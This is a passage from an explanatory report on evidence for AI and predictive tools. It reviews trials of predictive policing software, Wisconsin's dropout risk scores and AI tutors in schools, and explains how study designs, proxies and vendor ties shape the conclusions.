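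Higher bills may be more accurate. Professional coders in the Wisconsin trial found that billing diagnoses matched AI-written notes better than human-written ones. The extra revenue benefits the hospital, but insurers and patients pay it, and it is not evidence that anyone's health has improved.

### When a proxy is good enough

Clinicians' exhaustion is only a proxy for patients' health, but it is the right outcome to measure for a hospital that wants to relieve its staff. Such a hospital can reasonably buy a scribe based on the UCLA and Wisconsin trials. It still needs to know that patients are no worse off, because the UCLA physicians occasionally noticed clinically significant mistakes in the drafts. It could check this with a non-inferiority test, like the one Swedish researchers used for breast screening.

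AI Consult is meant to help patients, so the ratings used to judge it need a proven link to patients' health. Doctors can judge a blood pressure drug by its effect on blood pressure because trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. The Penda studies do not establish a link between better-rated notes and recovery. In the Nanjing kidney trial, clinicians changed treatment in response to alerts, but patients did no better.

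Measures that seem closer to patients can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been happier leaving with a drug they didn't need. A clinic that judged its care by how many patients went elsewhere could therefore reward inappropriate prescribing.

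Deployers can accept weaker evidence when a tool is cheap and unlikely to do harm. If AI Consult prevents a tenth of treatment failures, or two per 1,000 patients, the model costs about $20 for each failure it prevents. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Mateen is working to bring it to other health systems. A rollout staggered in random order, with the same patient follow-up, could include the hundreds of clinicians that Penda's trial lacked.

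## Predictive policing and later police software

Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Researchers began testing it in randomised trials in 2011. None of the trials described here showed that police prevent more crime with the software than with an ordinary map of recent crimes. Meanwhile, police departments adopted the software on much weaker evidence, such as a fall in crime since the previous year.

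### Predicting places and people

Place-based software divides a city into small squares and ranks them by the risk of a crime in the coming shift or month. Commanders send patrols to the highest-ranked squares. Person-based software ranks individuals by their risk of committing a violent crime or becoming the victim of one. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a review of the research, considers mistakes about places, which send patrols where they aren't needed, less serious than mistakes about people, who may come under police scrutiny for a crime that nobody has committed.

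Police concentrated their patrols long before they had this software. In hot-spot policing, analysts map recent crimes and commanders send officers where those crimes cluster. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of such efforts reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. Extra patrols in predicted squares might therefore reduce crime even if the software chose the squares no better than an analyst with a map. To find out what the software adds, researchers need a comparison group with the same number of officers, the same tactics and a conventional map.

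### The Shreveport trial

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial close to this design in 2012, and the research institute RAND evaluated it. The department's analysts built their own model from past property crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the time of year. Each month they estimated the chance of a property crime in every 400-by-400-foot square. They coloured a square orange if the chance was between 40% and 60%, and red if it was above 60%.

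Three of six districts, chosen at random, received the maps. From June to December, officers in those districts worked overtime in the orange and red squares. The three control districts also used overtime to fight property crime, but sent officers to places where such crimes had recently clustered.

Compared with the same seven months of 2011, property crimes fell 11% in districts with the predictive maps, from 357 to 318 per district, and 7% in districts without them, from 324 to 300. The drop was 16 crimes per district larger with the maps, with a standard error of 54, so the maps may have prevented as many as 120 crimes per district or led to about 90 more. RAND found no statistical evidence that the maps had reduced crime.

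One of RAND's three possible explanations is low statistical power. The trial had six districts, with around 50 property crimes a month in each, so crime in the districts with the maps would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Another explanation is that the department did not carry out its plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but they never did. In two districts under a shared command, dedicated patrols questioned suspicious people and interviewed neighbours after a crime. In the third district, officers fitted the work around emergency calls. Overtime across the three districts fell from about 1,200 hours a month at the start to just over 400 in the last four months.

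During the first four months, property crime fell by 35% in the more active command compared with its control districts. The programme might have worked while officers spent enough time on it. But the evaluators found this drop only after running many tests on the same data, and they noted that crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years.

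The remaining explanation is that the idea was flawed. The predicted squares changed little from month to month, and officers given new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. They thought the value came from the focused patrols, which gathered information and improved relations with residents. If they were right, a more accurate model would not have helped much.

A null result from such a small trial cannot show which explanation is correct. RAND recommended further trials in which both groups apply the same tactics with the same effort, so that only the source of the hot spots differs.

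### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), tested an algorithm that resembles models of earthquakes, in which one event makes others more likely for a while. It divides a police area into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the rate of crime in each box at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the box's long-run rate, and the sum covers its past crimes, which happened at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the rate, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. On average, each crime triggers θ further crimes. The software then chooses the 20 boxes with the highest rates for officers to patrol.

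In Kent, England, the researchers tested only the algorithm's accuracy, and officers on patrol never saw its predictions. The algorithm was more accurate than a police analyst in both districts. In one, 9.8% of crimes occurred in the algorithm's boxes and 6.8% in the analyst's. In the other, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%.

In Los Angeles, the researchers also tested whether the algorithm helped police prevent crime. Every day in each of three police divisions, the algorithm and an analyst each produced a map, and officers received one of them, chosen at random. The maps looked the same apart from the position of the boxes, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. Over 510 days of testing, the same officers used both kinds of map in the same neighbourhoods. Patrols went out with either map, so the design isolates the effect of having the algorithm choose the boxes instead of an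 analyst.

The paper's best-known result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, comes from relating daily crime counts to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, rather than from that comparison. Mohler and colleagues found that on days with the algorithm's map, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. They calculated that the average amount of patrol would prevent 4.3 of the 58.2 crimes a division could expect in a week if nobody patrolled the boxes, which is 7.4%.

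Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time, and emergency calls often drew them away, so their time there was not random. If busy days also tend to have more burglaries and car thefts, days with less patrol will have more crime even if the patrols prevent nothing.

The same calculation for the analysts' boxes gave an effect about half as large, which was not statistically significant. The two estimates differ by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.7, so the results do not establish that the algorithm was better.

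A more direct test is to count all the crimes on days with each map. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The published totals for the third division leave out some shifts, so they can't be compared in the same way. Chance could easily explain both differences, but there is too little data to rule out a modest benefit.

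Two of the paper's seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing services. Three more sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trials. The paper discloses the company ties. The random assignment was sound, but in the summary the authors chose to report a comparison with no patrol, which makes the software look more effective than a comparison with the analysts does. They also projected savings of $17 million a year for Los Angeles, again compared with no patrol.

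### Too few crimes in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe and colleagues, who reported no financial interest in the software they used, ran a larger experiment in Philadelphia in 2015. Every day, a program called HunchLab chose three squares in each police district, each 500 feet on a side, or slightly more than a city block. The researchers randomised 20 districts into four groups of five. In the first group, officers were told at the start of their shift where the squares were. In the second, officers were told the same, and a marked car also patrolled the squares throughout the shift. The third group did the same with an unmarked car. The fourth group was the control and worked as usual.

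In the three months devoted to property crime, districts with marked cars had 31% fewer such crimes in and around the squares than control districts. But the plausible range runs from 73% fewer to 78% more. The three months devoted to violent crime were even less informative, because the five control districts together had only 24 violent crimes in and around the squares during the patrolled hours.

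Even a precise estimate of the marked cars' effect would not have shown that the software worked. The control districts had no car assigned to particular blocks, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of HunchLab's choice of blocks from the benefit of a dedicated patrol. Ratcliffe and colleagues state explicitly that they set out to compare ways of patrolling, not to evaluate the software.

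The group without a dedicated car comes closer to testing the predictions themselves, because officers there knew where HunchLab predicted crime but had no additional resources. Property crime in and around the squares was 11% higher than in the control districts, with a plausible range from 57% lower to 175% higher. This gives no sign that the information alone helped, but the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

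The pope's visit in September 2015 made a longer property crime phase impractical. Two of the researchers, Taylor and Ratcliffe, asked in *Was the pope to blame?* (2020) whether more time would have helped. A property crime occurred inside the predicted squares on only about 15 of 450 shifts in the control districts, and on about six shifts in the districts with marked cars. The table shows the chance that different designs would have detected a difference of this size.

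| Design | Statistical power |
|---|---|
| The experiment as it was run | 14% |
| Twice as many days | 14% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of 5 | 24% |
| A city the size of London, with 23 districts in each group | 32% |
| Squares covering 5 times the area | 36% |
| Squares covering 10 times the area | 63% |
| Squares covering 15 times the area | 85% |

Doubling the length of the experiment barely helps because days in the same district resemble one another, as patients of the same clinician did in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Larger areas help because they contain more crimes. By another method of calculation, areas five times as large would have been enough.

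But those figures depend on the generous assumptions that crime rises in proportion to the area and that one car remains as effective when it has more streets to cover. Patrolling larger areas also exposes more residents to police attention, which Taylor and Ratcliffe want evaluators to count as a drawback. The software's effect is so hard to measure because it narrows a patrol down to a few blocks, which is also its main selling point.

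### Chicago's list of people

In 2013 the Chicago police began using the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people thought to be at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first version's model counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with someone who had been arrested with such a victim.

The department gave the names to district commanders without telling them what to do. For *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) observed 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their districts, and more than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Most commanders simply told officers to make more contact with the people on it.

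The department would not let the researchers choose at random who went on the list. It had planned to include the 20 highest-scoring people in each district and everyone above a certain score. A strict cut-off would have allowed a regression discontinuity study, but officials reviewed the names and left out some people with high scores, and some districts included people with lower ones.

Saunders and colleagues used this overlap to build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who resembled the people on the list in age, arrest history and risk score. The groups could still differ in unrecorded ways, such as what officials knew about someone when they reviewed the names.

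Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than the comparison group. The study was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list, so protecting everyone on it from homicide would have prevented fewer than 1% of the deaths.

The only clear difference was that people on the list had almost three times the odds of being arrested for a shooting, though this rests on nine arrests in that group and five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that they checked the list for suspects after a shooting. The list may therefore have helped detectives solve cases, or made them quicker to suspect the people on it, without changing how many people those on the list shot.

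Homicides in the city had begun to fall faster before the list existed, so the later drop could have been mistaken for an effect of the list. After the list was introduced, there were about four fewer homicides a month than expected from the long-term trend. Saunders and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the list had started in each of the six previous months. They found a similar or larger drop every time, including 6.3 fewer homicides a month when they assumed a February start.

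The model's developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This suggests that the newer version predicted much better, but not that the police could do anything useful with its predictions.

### What police departments relied on

Atlanta's police first used PredPol in two of the city's six zones in 2013. Over the following months, crime in those zones was 8% and 9% lower than a year earlier, while it was flat or rising elsewhere. The department then extended the software to the whole city. The police chief and PredPol's two founders, Mohler and Brantingham, published the figures in *Police Chief* magazine.

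Atlanta's figures at least include zones without the software, but the zones that got it were not chosen at random, and a few months of crime data from two zones are weak evidence. In Shreveport, crime in the districts with predictive maps fell by 11% from the previous year, more than in either Atlanta zone. Most of that reduction also occurred in the control districts, so without them Shreveport could have credited the maps with the full 11%.

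Los Angeles used predictive software for longer than most cities and collected far more data about it. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), from the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined PredPol and a programme called LASER. LASER kept a list of "chronic offenders" in each area and marked zones for extra patrols.

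The inspector general found that the department's areas chose chronic offenders in different ways, and that police had little or no contact with most of the people they listed. Officers also spent only about 30 minutes per day in each LASER zone on work they had initiated themselves.

Violent crime fell by 5% in the LASER zones from 2017 to 2018, and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of the 13 areas examined, and the same or worse in the other six. Field staff and commanders had chosen the zones, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the patrols.

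The department could not be sure how much patrolling it had done. Its tracking system recorded 138,498 hours of police presence in the zones in 2018, but 51% of those hours came from vehicles that were not in service. Three zones contained police premises, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the total. The inspector general cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the statistics, and MuckRock reported the problem under the headline *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*.

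The review also shows how a vendor's figure can spread. Summarising earlier research, it reported that patrols using PredPol's locations had reduced expected crime by 7.4%, twice the reduction from patrols using the analysts' locations. It did not mention that the analysts' figure was not statistically significant, or that the two estimates were too imprecise to tell apart.

After the review, the police chief planned changes to the list of chronic offenders, according to the Associated Press (2019). Seven months after the review, the department also announced changes to PredPol, while the chief defended location-based strategies, Government Technology reported. The evidence showed only that the department could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime, not that it had failed to do so.

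The department could have avoided this problem. Its officers had already taken part in a trial that randomly assigned which map they received each day. If the department had kept using an analyst's map on a random share of days as it extended PredPol to the rest of the city, it would have had years of comparable data by the time of the review.

### Recorded crime as an outcome

Most of these studies counted crimes in police records, but patrols can change how many crimes police record. Officers who spend more time on a street see more drug dealing and public drinking there. Residents who come to trust the police may also report more crimes. In Shreveport, officers said people in the patrolled areas had become more willing to offer information.

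Suppose a neighbourhood has 200 burglaries a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 100. Patrols then reduce burglaries to 180, but victims now report 60%. The police record 108, an apparent increase of 8%, although burglary has fallen by 10%. If people instead stopped reporting crimes because they resented the patrols, police records would make the patrols look more effective than they were.

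The problem is smaller when a study compares two maps that lead to similar amounts of patrol. Mohler and colleagues reasonably argue that under-reporting affected the algorithm's days and the analysts' days equally. This argument is weaker for the 7.4% figure, which compares more patrol with less. The problem also depends on the type of crime. Victims usually report a stolen car whether or not an officer is nearby, while police mostly discover drug offences themselves. Homicide is a better measure still because almost every killing is recorded, but it is too rare for most studies.

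Even reported crimes can be counted in the wrong shift. The Philadelphia researchers had to use the time when someone reported a property crime, because their data did not allow them to estimate when it had happened. If thieves broke into a car during a patrolled shift and the owner reported it after the shift ended, the theft counted toward the next shift.

Biased records can also distort the predictions. If police record more crime where they patrol more, a model trained on those records can send still more patrols to the same places. The additional offences those patrols find then make the predictions look accurate. Surveys of residents' experiences of crime and hospital records of gunshot wounds depend much less on where officers go. These sources can be too coarse to compare individual blocks, but they could help evaluate software across whole districts.

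Crime may also move to the next street when police target a place. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* therefore ranks highest the studies that tested place-based prediction in the field and checked for such displacement. Field studies without that check come next, followed by tests of accuracy on past data and then studies that only identify possible predictors of crime. The reviewers judged that only six of 161 studies offered strong evidence.

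### Did measurement improve with later tools?

Researchers have used better study designs to evaluate some newer police software, including software that writes reports. Axon's Draft One uses a language model to draft reports from body-camera audio, and the company promoted it as a way to save time. *No Man's Hand* (Ian Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Officers who had the software did not finish their reports significantly faster than those without it.

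Saving time is only a proxy for better policing, but it was the promised benefit, so it was fair to test. A trial of writing speed cannot show whether the drafts contain more errors, or whether officers who edit a draft remember events differently from those who write their own account, and a police force would also need to know both.

Gunshot detection systems use microphones and software to locate gunfire and alert the police. They may bring officers to a shooting sooner, but this matters only if fewer people are shot or more of the wounded survive. In *Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties*, Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2021) studied 68 US counties between 1999 and 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. The microphones usually cover only part of a county, so county-level results could hide a local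 benefit.

*Gunshot Detection Technology Effect on Gun Violence in Kansas City, Missouri* (Eric Piza and colleagues, 2024) studied a smaller area, comparing places covered by the microphones with a weighted group of similar places elsewhere in the city. Police collected more ballistic evidence where they had the system, but shootings did not fall. The kidney alerts in Nanjing likewise changed what staff did without a measurable improvement in the outcome.

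The UK has made less progress in measuring the effect of live facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers stop people when the software finds a match. The force publishes the numbers of alerts, false alerts and arrests from its deployments. False alerts measure accuracy. Arrests are closer to a useful outcome, particularly when the person is wanted for a serious offence, but the count includes people whom officers would soon have found anyway and leaves out what the same officers could have achieved elsewhere.

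A force could measure the difference by listing suitable places and dates and randomly choosing which ones get the cameras. On the remaining dates, it would send the same number of officers with the same watchlist but no facial recognition. It could then compare how many wanted people officers found with and without the cameras, and check how many of the people they missed on the dates without cameras were arrested within the next few months.

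## Dropout predictions in Wisconsin schools

In 2012 Wisconsin began giving its public schools a dropout risk score for every student in the middle grades. The scores ranked students well, but no large study measured their effect on graduation until 2023, when outside researchers analysed records the state already held. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found no clear evidence that the scores had raised graduation rates. They also argued that the state could have chosen whom to help just as well without scoring individual students.

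### What the system predicted

The Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated a student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so late graduates counted the same as dropouts. About 90% of Wisconsin students graduate on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was 94% for White students and 75% for Black students, and the state wanted to narrow that gap.

The state's education department built DEWS from administrative records it already had to collect, according to *Of Needles and Haystacks* (Knowles, 2015). The models used more than 40 pieces of information, including attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, race, disability and family income, as well as averages for the student's year group. Every year the department trained new models on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example,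 used data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) describes how school staff logged on to a state website to see each student's score from 0 to 100 and a colour for the level of risk (green for low, yellow for moderate, red for high). About 11% of students were red and 6% yellow. Counsellors mainly used the predictions to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the red group but did not require it, and each school decided whether to offer counselling, tutoring or anything else.

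Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow and just under 70% of those labelled red. The colours clearly separated students by risk, although most students in the high-risk red group graduated on time.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time, but students graduated more often than their scores implied, and the error was larger for White students. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating on time, White students scored around 35 and non-White students around 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were at equal risk.

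### Students on either side of the line

Because a cut-off determined the colours, Perdomo and colleagues could use regression discontinuity, as the Stanford researchers did with deterioration alerts. The department set the cut-off at 0.785 and gave each student's predicted chance a margin of error, usually about 0.03 in each direction. It labelled students red if the upper end of the margin was below 0.785 (a predicted chance below about 0.755), green if the lower end was above 0.785, and yellow otherwise.

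The main comparison covered 1,888 students whose upper end was within 0.01 of the cut-off. Their predicted chances were almost the same, but those just below the line were red and those just above it were yellow. The researchers wanted to know

τ = E[Y(red) − Y(yellow) | u = 0.785],

where Y is 1 if a student graduates on time and 0 otherwise, and u is the upper end of the margin. They estimated τ by fitting a straight line to the graduation rate on each side:

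Y = α + τR + γ(u − 0.785) + βR(u − 0.785).

R is 1 for red students and 0 for yellow ones. The slope is γ on the yellow side and γ + β on the red side, and τ is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

This method assumes that graduation rates would otherwise have changed smoothly across the cut-off and that nobody manipulated the scores. The researchers found no suspicious cluster of scores on either side, and the students on both sides had similar attendance, race and family income.

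| Comparison | Distance from cut-off | Students | Effect on on-time graduation, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red instead of yellow | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 (−2.0 to 11.6) |
| Red instead of yellow | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 (−4.0 to 15.5) |
| Red instead of yellow | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 (−2.5 to 7.3) |
| Yellow instead of green | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |

The main result makes a loss of more than two points or a gain of more than about 12 unlikely. A five-point gain would be impressive, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, and the estimate halves when the researchers include students twice as far from the cut-off.

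Regression discontinuity needs many more students than a randomised trial to reach the same precision, about four times as many in this study. By the sample-size rule, a trial with 1,888 students and a graduation rate of 83% would have had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. The researchers had that chance only for an effect of about ten points, because they also had to estimate a slope on each side of the cut-off. The department could have run a randomised trial by showing a random half of yellow students as red. Across the study's four year groups, the trial would have included about 13,000 students, enough to detect an effect of about two points.

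The comparison also measures the effect of giving a student a red label instead of a yellow one, which can differ from the effect of having DEWS. Staff could see the scores as well as the colours, so a counsellor might have treated students with scores of 75 and 76 alike. DEWS could then have helped both without producing a gap in outcomes at the cut-off. But if red students got help at the expense of yellow ones, the gap would overstate the benefit.

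It is also uncertain which schools were using DEWS at the time, because the surviving log-in records begin in 2018, after all four year groups had entered high school. About two-thirds of districts logged on each year from then on, and the researchers limited their main comparison to students from districts that logged on every year. Some of those districts may not have looked at the scores when it mattered for these students, which would make any real effect look smaller.

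### Choosing schools instead of students

In the second part of the study, Perdomo and colleagues examined whether schools needed individual predictions at all. They trained two new models on the same students. One used only facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending per pupil. The other also used the student's own record. The researchers then tested both models on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% with the lowest predicted chance of graduating on time under each model. Of the students selected using only school and district data, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of those selected using individual records as well.

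The individual records made the predictions more accurate, but the researchers argue that the added accuracy would hardly increase the number of students who graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade. If extra help raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, giving it to 11% of a grade, or 7,150 students, would add about 358 graduates, whichever list the state uses. The school-based list would do worse only if it included many students who were already too likely to graduate to gain five points. The individual model gave no student on that list more than an 85% chance of graduating.

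This argument assumes the help works equally well for both groups. If it instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate on time, the individual list would produce about 349 additional graduates and the school-based list 286. But students on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help. The study cannot settle this, because it did not measure how the effect of help varies with a student's risk.

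The two lists perform similarly because Wisconsin's school districts are highly segregated by income and race. Even with individual records, the model gave most students in the same school nearly the same chance of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of students who left without a diploma. A ranking adds little to a counsellor's decisions in a school where most students are at similar risk. It may also add little in a small rural school, where teachers already know their students. Small districts did use DEWS less.

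If individual scores add so little, the state should spend less on refining them and more on the schools where most dropouts are. It could also pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be assigned student by student. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding help that works. However, their school-based approach gives low priority to struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the students tested were not on the school-based list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

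The finding may not apply to places where students in the same school differ more than they do in Wisconsin, and the researchers warn against applying it to New York City. In a simulation for Guatemala and Honduras, the World Bank's *Who will drop out of school?* found that choosing students by individual prediction, rather than targeting poor municipalities or high-dropout schools, could cut misallocation of resources by 30 to 80%. That figure measures how well help is targeted, not whether it keeps students in school.

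### Trials that found a benefit

A trial in Guatemala did measure whether students stayed in school. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, randomly assigned 4,000 primary schools to four equal groups. In the first, principals and sixth-grade teachers received a guide and half a day's training on how to keep students in school. The second also received a list of students whom a model had flagged as at risk. The third received the training, the list and monthly reminders, and the fourth received nothing.

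Across the three groups that received help, the programme reduced the dropout rate before seventh grade by 1.3 percentage points, from a starting rate of about 36%. It cost $2.91 per student, or roughly $220 for each dropout it prevented. The schools that received help happened to start with higher dropout rates than the control schools, so the researchers compared changes over time rather than final rates.

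It is unclear whether the predictions were responsible for the fall in dropout. Dropout fell by 1.5 points with training alone, by 1.1 points with training and the list, and by 1.3 points with all three. The model identified 82% of future dropouts, while school staff had officially flagged fewer than 5%, but staff may have recognized more at-risk students and not flagged them because doing so created extra paperwork. The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, and the list may still have reduced dropout by another half a point or so.

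The list may have changed who benefited. With training alone, dropout fell by 3.2 points among boys and not at all among girls. Principals tended to overestimate boys' risk relative to girls'. In the schools that received the list, boys and girls benefited about equally, which suggests that the list corrected this bias.

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 73 US high schools with 37,671 students. About half of the schools introduced a warning system that included a seven-step process for reviewing data and helping students. After a year, 10% of students in these schools were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the control schools, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. Perdomo and colleagues mention the improvement in attendance but not the reduction in course failures.

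It is unclear how the system achieved this, since schools that had it did not offer more or different kinds of help than the others. The share of students with too few credits to graduate on time was 14% in both groups, and the trial ended too early to measure graduation. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar system in 41 high schools, some of which got a half-time staff member to run it. Chronic absence fell there too, but the trial found no significant effect on its two main outcomes, average attendance and credits earned.

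The largest effect on graduation comes from a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Students in the programme received advice as well as monitoring, so the result does not show that predictions alone would have helped.

### The state's response

On October 12, 2023, less than a month after Perdomo and colleagues completed the latest version of their study, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew DEWS. It told school districts in a letter that it was pausing the system to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff". The letter did not mention the study, although its contact person was one of the officials the researchers had thanked for providing data.

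Students had also objected to DEWS. In December 2023 The Markup published an essay by Black students from Wisconsin who had been shocked to learn that the system existed and that it used race to predict their futures. In August 2026 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction still had a notice on its website that it was evaluating the system's future. It advised districts to use their own data in the meantime.

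### Evaluation from existing records

Part of the delay in evaluating DEWS was unavoidable. The first eighth-graders in the study received their scores in 2013–14 and could not graduate until 2018. One year group would have included only about 470 students close enough to the cut-off, far too few for a useful estimate. But the department could have checked attendance and suspensions after one year.

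Cost does not explain the rest of the delay. The department already had the scores, the cut-off and the graduation records, so the researchers did not need to recruit schools or survey students. They mainly needed access, time and someone who knew how to analyse the data. Much earlier, the department had been curious about a different question, which was how middle school principals perceived and used DEWS. *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study* (Feathers, 2023), a records request by the reporter Todd Feathers, quotes a 2016 paper describing a study of that question.

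A school district can run such an evaluation without outside researchers, as Pasco County, Florida, did. In 2018–19 it introduced an attendance warning system that alerted staff when a student had missed seven days of school and again at 18. Yusuf Canbolat, a district analyst, applied regression discontinuity to two years of the district's attendance records. *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, from Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, reports that he found no overall effect at either threshold. The 18-day alerts appeared to reduce chronic absence among better-off students from 5.9% to 4.0%, but they did not help poorer students.

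The benefit in this one subgroup may be a chance finding. Teachers and social workers also told Canbolat that unstable housing, illness in the family and younger siblings who needed care kept poorer students at home. The district has since begun to reconsider what support it offers these families.

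## AI tutors in schools and universities

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI tutors in several countries, and the results range from substantial gains to lower grades. Much of this variation arises because teachers in some trials built lessons around the tutor, while students in others could choose whether to use it. Most schools see only log-in counts and studies of frequent users for the products they buy, and these cannot show whether students learn more because of a tool.

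### Gains when teachers led the lessons

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot that mostly responds to students with questions rather than solutions. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini in half their maths lessons for eight weeks, and the others had their usual lessons. Teachers using Gemini set the goals of each lesson, had students work in pairs on a shared device, and led a discussion afterwards. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

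The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference would be about four points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of this size would move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile.

Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* described the gain over eight weeks as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is so large partly because it is based on average progress in low- and middle-income countries, where a year of school adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, which by the same conversion is about two months to about three years of progress.

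Students who were already good at maths gained the most. For a student who started one standard deviation below average, the estimated gain was only about 0.06. The trial also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the devices, the pair work and the new lesson format that came with it. Google acknowledges that the teachers' contribution was essential.

University lecturers have had similar success with AI they designed for their own courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), exam scores rose from earlier terms by 0.32 standard deviations more in classes with the AI than in classes without it (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the exams were on paper and supervised, so students could not use AI on them.

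### A tutor that students seldom asked

Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a non-profit provider of online lessons and exercises. It gives hints and asks questions but is set up not to supply answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in maths and attended short daily remedial sessions. In each school, one or two of the three grades, chosen at random, spent those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software.

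Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per year than the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised for almost twice as many hours. These gains are small, but the software cost only about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring typically adds 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations and costs several thousand dollars.

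The AI tutor probably contributed little. In the second year, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical student consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students also made requests unrelated to math, such as for a joke or an essay on the history of pizza. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but students did not write noticeably more.

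In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reported that Khanmigo did not improve results beyond Khan Academy practice alone. The trial could not test this directly, because no group had Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared the gain per hour of practice, about 0.007 standard deviations, with the gain in an earlier, non-randomised study of Khan Academy without the tutor, which found 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used their practice time best. The conclusion is plausible because students rarely used the tutor, but a third group with the same exercises and no chatbot would have tested it directly.

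### Lower grades in Maryland

The provost of the University of Maryland asked for a trial before offering an AI study assistant to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). In autumn 2025, 15 instructors chosen at random from a group of 30 added the assistant to their course websites. It used GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor selected. The trial included 2,379 students.

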